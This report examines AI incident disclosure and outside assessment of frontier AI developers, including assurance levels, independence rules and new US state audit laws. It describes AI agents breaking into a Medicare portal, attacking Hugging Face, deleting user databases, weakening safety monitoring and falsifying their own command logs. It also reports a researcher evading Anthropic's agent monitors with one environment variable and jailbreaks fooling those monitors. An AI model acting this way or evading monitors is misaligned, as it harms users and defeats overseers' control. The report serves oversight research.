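In the next case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not done so because the misbehaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. This is a weak reason, because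 a repeated failure shows that the first was not a fluke. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards".

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, explains what the company will disclose and what each report will include. It came with six cases from the previous six months. Fortune reported that the total had reached 19 by mid-October, with most cases dating from May or June. Later that month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. The framework has made OpenAI's reporting much more regular, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides which cases qualify.

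The breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly an incident report can be passed on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

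| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
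| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took another 29 days to notify the agency, which is harder to defend because its security team had already documented the case. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and described "a way to make the server carry out instructions", much as an outside researcher would report a bug. It did usefully add that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency. The government also lost time, because nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours and senior officials heard about it only after nine days.

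Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Announcing the breach before the agency had fixed the portal could have drawn other attackers. That risk was a reason to delay telling the public, but also a reason to tell the agency at once, through a contact who would read the message.

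Users are another source of reports. In July, several software developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged the complaints in its incident monitor as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Incident databases like this one rely largely on public information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that this leaves out the sensitive records investigators need to find the cause, such as an agent's chain of thought. Usually only the developer or the customer can find out why an agent deleted a database.

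### How a narrow finding becomes an endorsement

People can drop the conditions from an accurate report when they repeat it. SecureBio found that versions of Astra with full production safeguards refused every request in one test about evading DNA screening. A salesperson might shorten this to "Astra refuses dangerous biology requests", and a customer might remember only that independent experts had found it safe. Both accounts would omit the version that refused 2.1% of requests, and SecureBio's warning that a jailbreak could get past the classifiers and that OpenAI could switch them off for trusted users.

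In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating research in fields such as weapons and AI. *Behold Mythos!* summarised this judgement as Anthropic being "not worried" about such acceleration. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

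Developers' own summaries can lead a hurried reader to mistake external testing for approval of a model. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic follows its conclusion about AI research with the sentence "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." The sentence concerns only one risk, and "consistent with" may mean only that the testers found nothing that contradicted Anthropic's conclusion.

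Many people also treat a model's release as proof that it passed its tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings cover the model's abilities, so OpenAI has to justify the release by its safeguards. Developers could prevent some of the confusion by stating the test conditions in the sentence people are most likely to quote, such as "With all its safeguards on, Astra refused every request in one test of DNA screening evasion."

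## What outside assessors examine and how much access they get

The statement that independent experts tested a model can mean they spent a few days with a product anyone can buy, or months working in the developer's offices. Readers need to know how much access the assessors had, because assessors can vouch only for what the developer let them see.

### Who the assessors are and why developers invite them

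One reason to invite outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that they can study material too sensitive to publish and then share their evidence and conclusions. Outsiders are also under less pressure to approve a model in time for its release date. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer's safety staff can face this pressure, and that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. An assessor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practice.

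Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Government testers may also know classified facts, for example about weapons, that a developer's staff don't. But they depend on what the developer supplies and when. The UK institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, as in financial auditing. They doubt that governments could audit the whole industry, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists.

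Specialist research groups, many of them non-profits, do much of the published work. METR evaluates models before release and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and SecureBio tests biological capabilities. Commercial firms also take part. Anthropic has engaged the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and OpenAI is working with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient with their clients, and non-profits that rely on developers for access have a similar one.

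Outside assessors may do different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes between confirming the developer's work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. An outsider who only supplies expertise may greatly improve the developer's tests, but gives the public no independent opinion of the results.

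### Three assessments by METR

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR examined the argument along with non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim, which doesn't mean that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) made both the original and an updated review available, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

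A reviewer who works from documents can find weak arguments but will seldom find faults that the developer doesn't know about. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for such faults by attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning one in which outsiders have employee-like access.

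The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model. Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The researcher could disguise the source of an agent's traffic, and so avoid the monitors, by changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads as it runs). METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also caused the monitors to miss all the work that an agent handed to subagents, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the attack came with a warning to the monitor.

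METR thought these findings were less serious than they sound. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. The reasoning seems to be that a model, unlike a visiting researcher, plans in text that a monitor can read. If so, the conclusion holds only while models keep planning that way.

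The assessment involved only one person and a subset of the monitors, and METR's published account mentions no test of whether staff respond to alerts in time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the broader exercise that included this assessment, which was on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. All four companies answered a detailed questionnaire and let METR publish without their approval. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

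METR had much less freedom when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, far more than they could read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

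The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the assignment. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their own commands. Because METR and Redwood disclosed these limits, readers can see that the report is good evidence of how the agents cooperated during that week but can't show whether similar behaviour began earlier.

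### Which claims each form of access can test

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that even those who test models before release often get limited information and little time.

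| Access | A claim the assessor can check | What the assessor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refuses a certain kind of request | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the safeguards on the released product work |
| Final version, with its safeguards on | The safeguards block attacks on the product that people will use | Whether the developer will change them later |
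| Written reasoning | The model solved the task as intended and showed no sign of suspecting a test | Whether the model had reasons that it did not write down |
| Weights and internal activity | The model isn't hiding an ability that further training would reveal | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal documents and logs | The developer followed its own rules before release | What nobody recorded |
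| Staff | People follow the written procedures in practice | What staff are unwilling to say |
| Live internal systems | The monitors would catch a misbehaving agent | Whether they will still do so after the next update |

An assessor who lacks the access needed to check a claim can't make up for it by running more tests. In the GPT-5.5 case, thousands of attacks on an earlier configuration would not have shown whether the final safeguards worked.

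Assessors who see a model's written reasoning, and not only its final answers, may learn from it that the model suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) reports this for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, and expects more capable models to become better at hiding such suspicions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80%.

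Weights are the hardest thing for a developer to share, because a leak would be disastrous. One solution is a secure computing environment that protects both the developer's model and the assessor's test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in production. Another solution is for the assessor to work at the developer's offices on one of the developer's laptops, so that sensitive material never leaves.

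Documents and interviews work best together. An engineer may mention that a team routinely skips a step in the written procedure, and assessors can then check the logs to see how often. Interviews are limited because staff may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to a channel that the assessors can't see.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how much confidence an audit can give. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

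| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Assumptions about the developer's honesty | Confidence gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system and the decisions about it | Several versions through an interface, with written reasoning and control over safety filters; a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value | Limited: the auditor found no glaring problems |
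| AAL-2 | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, incident records and interviews | Months | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | Moderate: the auditor could find negligence and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3 | Potentially everything the company does | All models, training data, relevant records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years | The company may cut corners, but has not compromised the monitoring itself | High: the auditor would catch most concealment |
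| AAL-4 | The whole company, including its hardware | As at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | None: the company may be trying hard to cheat | Very high: the auditor could detect deliberate deception, except by wholly new methods |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as a company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and would take heavy investment to reach even in 2027.

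They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so a lack of qualified people is likely to limit audits more than a lack of money.

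Assessments don't always fit one level. METR's researcher at Anthropic had access well beyond AAL-1, but it covered one system and lasted only three weeks. An audit report should therefore state the audit's scope and access as well as its level.

Accountants have long used a simpler, two-level scale. An accountant giving limited assurance, for instance on a company's half-year figures, mainly questions managers and looks for odd patterns, then reports that nothing suggested the figures were wrong. An accountant giving reasonable assurance, the standard for a full annual audit, tests records and controls, confirms balances with banks, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not a guarantee.

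An AAL-1 conclusion resembles limited assurance. In Brundage and colleagues' example, auditors with three weeks of access "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The value of such a finding depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked. In the AAL-2 example, the auditors make a positive statement that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release rules.

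An AAL-2 audit still falls short of a full financial audit in one respect, because AAL-2 auditors assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. Accountants plan an annual audit to detect material fraud as well as honest mistakes. Even so, full financial audits missed the frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, and many investors still think that an audit rules fraud out. Frontier auditors could face the same misunderstanding, even though their audits are weaker.

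### Embedded assessments

An assessor inside the company can follow up a surprising answer on the same day and test the live system instead of a copy. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and ongoing access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

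Charnock, Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI later that month, set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| What can the assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as internal staff who do similar work |
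| How long do they stay? | Continuously, or for flexible periods until that is feasible |
| When do assessments take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | An agreement in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow limits on what the developer can redact |
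| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

They chose to start with these three areas because all of them concern how developers use AI internally, which outsiders can hardly assess from a distance. For the first area, monitoring, assessors would ask whether the monitors cover the agents' most consequential activity, recognise harm, and alert someone in time. High overall coverage can still leave a serious gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

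Security controls matter when monitoring fails. Assessors would test them by trying to get an agent out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, and by checking whether it could obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task doesn't require. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, nobody had tried such an assessment. Developers may be especially reluctant to allow one, because a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker.

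For alignment, assessors would examine versions of a model saved during training, because a worrying tendency can appear and then become invisible before release. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't observe such a trend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

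Charnock and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive details from the quarterly reports, but not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to give the assessors a specific reason.

Anthropic was the first to start under the September commitments. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results. The team has six people, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but did not promise either the same access in that announcement.

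OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research group that develops tools for understanding AI systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

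The OpenAI programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the pledge, and hopes OpenAI will use it as a step towards something stronger. Access lasts for fixed terms of six weeks and four months, rather than being continuous as Charnock and colleagues recommend. However, Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to see what it could not examine.

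### Outside assessors and internal teams

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes and corporate governance, but can't replace them. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independence, special expertise and a fresh view. It also notes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. METR's experience supports the Forum's view. One skilled researcher needed three weeks to examine part of one monitoring system, and a developer makes far more safety decisions than any outside team could review.

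Brundage and colleagues agree that audits don't replace internal work. The main disagreement is over who decides how much outsiders can examine. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors "where appropriate" and choosing the timing and depth. Under that approach, a developer could ask an outsider to repeat a few tests but withhold access to its monitoring and release decisions. Under the proposal from Charnock and colleagues, assessors would get relevant information by default, and the developer would have to justify a refusal. Their approach is more convincing where an assessment is meant to reassure the public, because a developer that chooses what outsiders see can steer them away from its weakest point without lying.

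### Whether assessments can keep up with the models

Many people object that an audited model is out of date by the time the auditor finishes. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A three-month audit that began the day Mythos 5 was released would have ended at about the time Mythos 5.1 came out. Assessments of internal systems have the same problem, because developers keep changing their agents' tools, permissions and monitors.

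The objection is strong against a single certificate for a single model, but weaker against assessing a company, because its parts change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture and how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tools would monitor filters, permissions and model behaviour for changes. A conclusion would lapse as soon as one of its key assumptions stopped being true.

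For example, an auditor might conclude in June that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, on condition that the developer changes neither the filter nor the model behind it. If the developer loosens the filter in August, the conclusion lapses that day and the auditor tests the new version. The auditor's findings on who has the authority to approve a release would still stand. Retesting only the filter is much quicker than repeating the whole audit, but it works only if the auditor learns of the change.

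Continuous access makes that more likely, which is the main reason Charnock and colleagues prefer it to periodic reviews. Assessors who stay also don't have to negotiate a new contract or learn the company's systems from scratch each time, and they can check that a fix still works after the next update. American regulators already do this in other industries, keeping at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

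Assessors who stay for years may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings from time to time, or rotating the assessors, though each new arrival then has to learn the systems. The larger difficulty is that six people can't follow every change at a frontier developer, so they will depend on automated monitoring to decide where to look. METR's researcher bypassed Anthropic's monitors by changing one setting, so embedded assessors will have to keep testing the monitoring they rely on.

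## Who is qualified and independent enough to assess a developer

In most private assessments, the developer chooses the assessor, grants access and usually pays any fee. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. The developer often sets the scope too, as OpenAI did for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". Government institutes also test models, so the claim is too strong, but the description fits most private assessors.

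Assessors need to be competent as well as independent. These requirements can conflict, because many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them while working for a developer.

### Enron and the rules that followed

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since companies pay for their own audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and its staff shredded documents as investigators closed in. Both companies collapsed. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Andersen to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, but the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

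The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the power to hire auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. Lead partners must rotate off a client after five years. If a member of the audit team leaves to become the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. Assessors of frontier models don't yet work under such a complete set of rules.

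### Ties that a checklist can miss

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions with a checklist. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

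Bak-Coleman gives several examples of ties between evaluators and the developers they assess. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company ahead of its stock market listing. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

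These cases do not show that a tie changed a finding. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, and a careful evaluator would apply that requirement to all three. But readers can't detect a softened conclusion from the report alone, so other fields require disclosure whether or not anyone suspects bias. The journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

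An assessor's ties to a developer's competitor matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines: an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on related recommendations. Frontier assessors could apply a similar rule to a developer's former employees, letting them explain its systems to the team but not decide the report's conclusions.

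An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a conflict of interest that is harder to regulate, because there is no contract or payment to disclose. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A group that mainly tests unreleased models would have more to lose. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current assessment landscape unsustainable, and the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would provide both funding and accreditation. Independent funding would make it easier to criticise a developer that pays for assessments, but only a legal right of access would stop the developer from refusing access next time.

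### Why few assessors have all the skills

A full assessment needs people who can test models, people who can test security, and people who can audit controls. METR's researcher needed technical skill to get round Anthropic's monitors. An experienced auditor would be more useful for finding out whether managers had skipped a required approval before some of last year's releases, because auditors know which records to sample and what to ask when one is missing. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators from assurance professionals, and thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

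According to research by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, AI auditors also have to judge a system's wider effects on society. The research found no clear route into the job, and most firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. It covered AI auditing in general, and the shortage of qualified auditors is probably worse for frontier models, which few people outside the developers have been able to study closely.

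Mixed teams, or several firms with different skills, are the obvious solution. Someone still has to take responsibility for the overall conclusion. Otherwise, each firm may report that the part it assessed was sound while nobody examines how the parts fit together.

### Ways to certify an assessor

Customers can't easily judge an assessor's skills, and many have little power to demand proof. The European think tank interface observes that a carmaker can insist that its suppliers get certified, while a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept that company's terms. Governments have therefore considered several ways to vouch for assessors.

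| Method | What it checks | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | One person's knowledge and skills | A professional body | The UK's long-term plan | A qualified person may work for a firm with conflicts |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | A certification body, using a technical standard | A possible future certificate for the British Standards Institution's algorithm tests | Methods change faster than certificates |
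| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | A national accreditation body | The UK's pilot for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Few suitable standards exist |
| Registration | Who the auditor is and which methods it declares | A government agency | California's AB 1405 | A registered auditor may still be bad at the work |
| Designation or licensing | A firm's expertise and independence | A government agency | California's SB 813; Virginia has studied a licence | The agency has to know what good work looks like |

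The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) compares professional certification, process certification and accreditation. It describes a British market of 524 companies that employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Outside assurers were a fairly small part of that market, and most of the work has little to do with frontier models. Quality was hard to judge, since none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation with British accreditation. The roadmap also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) called the field fragmented and largely ad hoc.

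The government chose to start with the people who carry out assurance. It thought process certification would be expensive and slow, because a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year. Certifying a method might also give the false impression that experts agree on it. Accreditation seemed premature because assurers offer such varied services and have few standards to meet. The government thought it was too early even for a regulated profession, so it planned a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and later develop certification or registration, perhaps starting with auditors.

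The roadmap gives no date for certification. The consortium was to write the code of ethics in its first year, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods was to open for applications in spring 2026. More seriously, the government's list of four barriers (quality, skills, access to information and innovation) leaves out independence. The code may help, but certified auditors would still have to worry about whether the developer will hire them again.

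### What California and Virginia enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with Californian law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help make a weapon would probably fall outside that definition.

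To register under AB 1405, auditors must describe their services, certifications and procedures, but the law doesn't require them to pass an exam. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so the bodies that write those standards will decide much of what an audit involves. Auditors must describe any important gaps in evidence or access in their report. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

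The law's rules on conflicts would catch some of the ties that Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1's checklist.

| Tie | AEF-1's checklist, according to Bak-Coleman | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Job talks with the developer during the assessment | No specific question | Forbids them |
| A job at the developer in the past year | No specific question | Bars the person from the audit if the job involved its subject |
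| Past consulting for the developer | No specific question | Forbids auditors to evaluate their own work; a general test covers other ties |
| A competitor's stake in the assessor | Requires disclosure | A general test of whether the tie would impair independence |
| Hope of future access | No rule | No specific rule |

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable audit and apply for a job there days later.

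GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It decides who qualifies but does not set a safety standard for models, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

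The enacted law is much weaker than earlier versions. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill was part of a plan by the non-profit Fathom to give companies some legal immunity if they proved that they met safety standards. By July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. Technology trade associations opposed it. The final text has neither the commission nor the immunity, and courts may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Dropping the immunity was an improvement, because a company that chooses its own assessor should not also get legal protection based on the result.

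Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although a new Illinois law requires annual independent audits. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, Californian companies may be buying audits two years before the register opens.

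Virginia has so far only ordered a study. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), HB 797 would originally have created a state licence for verification organisations. The governor approved a reduced version on 8 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). The final text requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for such organisations is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission has to consider a licence only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition overstates the law by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation.

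### When "independent" has no definition

In a White House accord from September, AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks such a promise means little if nobody defines independence. By Desai's account, the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. One developer could keep the promise by hiring a demanding assessor and giving it wide access, and another by hiring the firm that had designed its controls and giving it a narrow scope.

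Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if such promises required accredited assessors. This is a reason for caution about Desai's remedies, which include minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. But the criticism is sound, and the example of a firm checking its own controls closely resembles what Andersen's consulting work made possible at Enron.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal requirement for outside evaluators, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. They would see the unredacted risk report and publish their own view of it, including any disagreement about the level of risk. As long as they protected confidential information, they would generally be free to publish what they liked,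 including complaints about how the developer had treated them. These terms deal with scope and publication better than a rule about money alone would. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and someone would have to decide who was qualified.

### The case against licensing too early

Licensing assessors can entrench poor methods. If California had written an exam for frontier assessors in 2023, the exam would have covered little of what METR now does inside Anthropic, and firms would have trained their staff to pass it. The UK government had a similar concern about certifying methods. SB 813 reduces this risk by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly, but criteria updated every two years would still be several models behind.

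Large accounting firms could also gain an advantage that has little to do with skill in testing models. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, and accountants' rules on conflicts of interest are far more developed than those of AI evaluators. But the accounting standards were developed for other kinds of audits, and a firm can comply with them without employing anyone who knows how to elicit a model's abilities.

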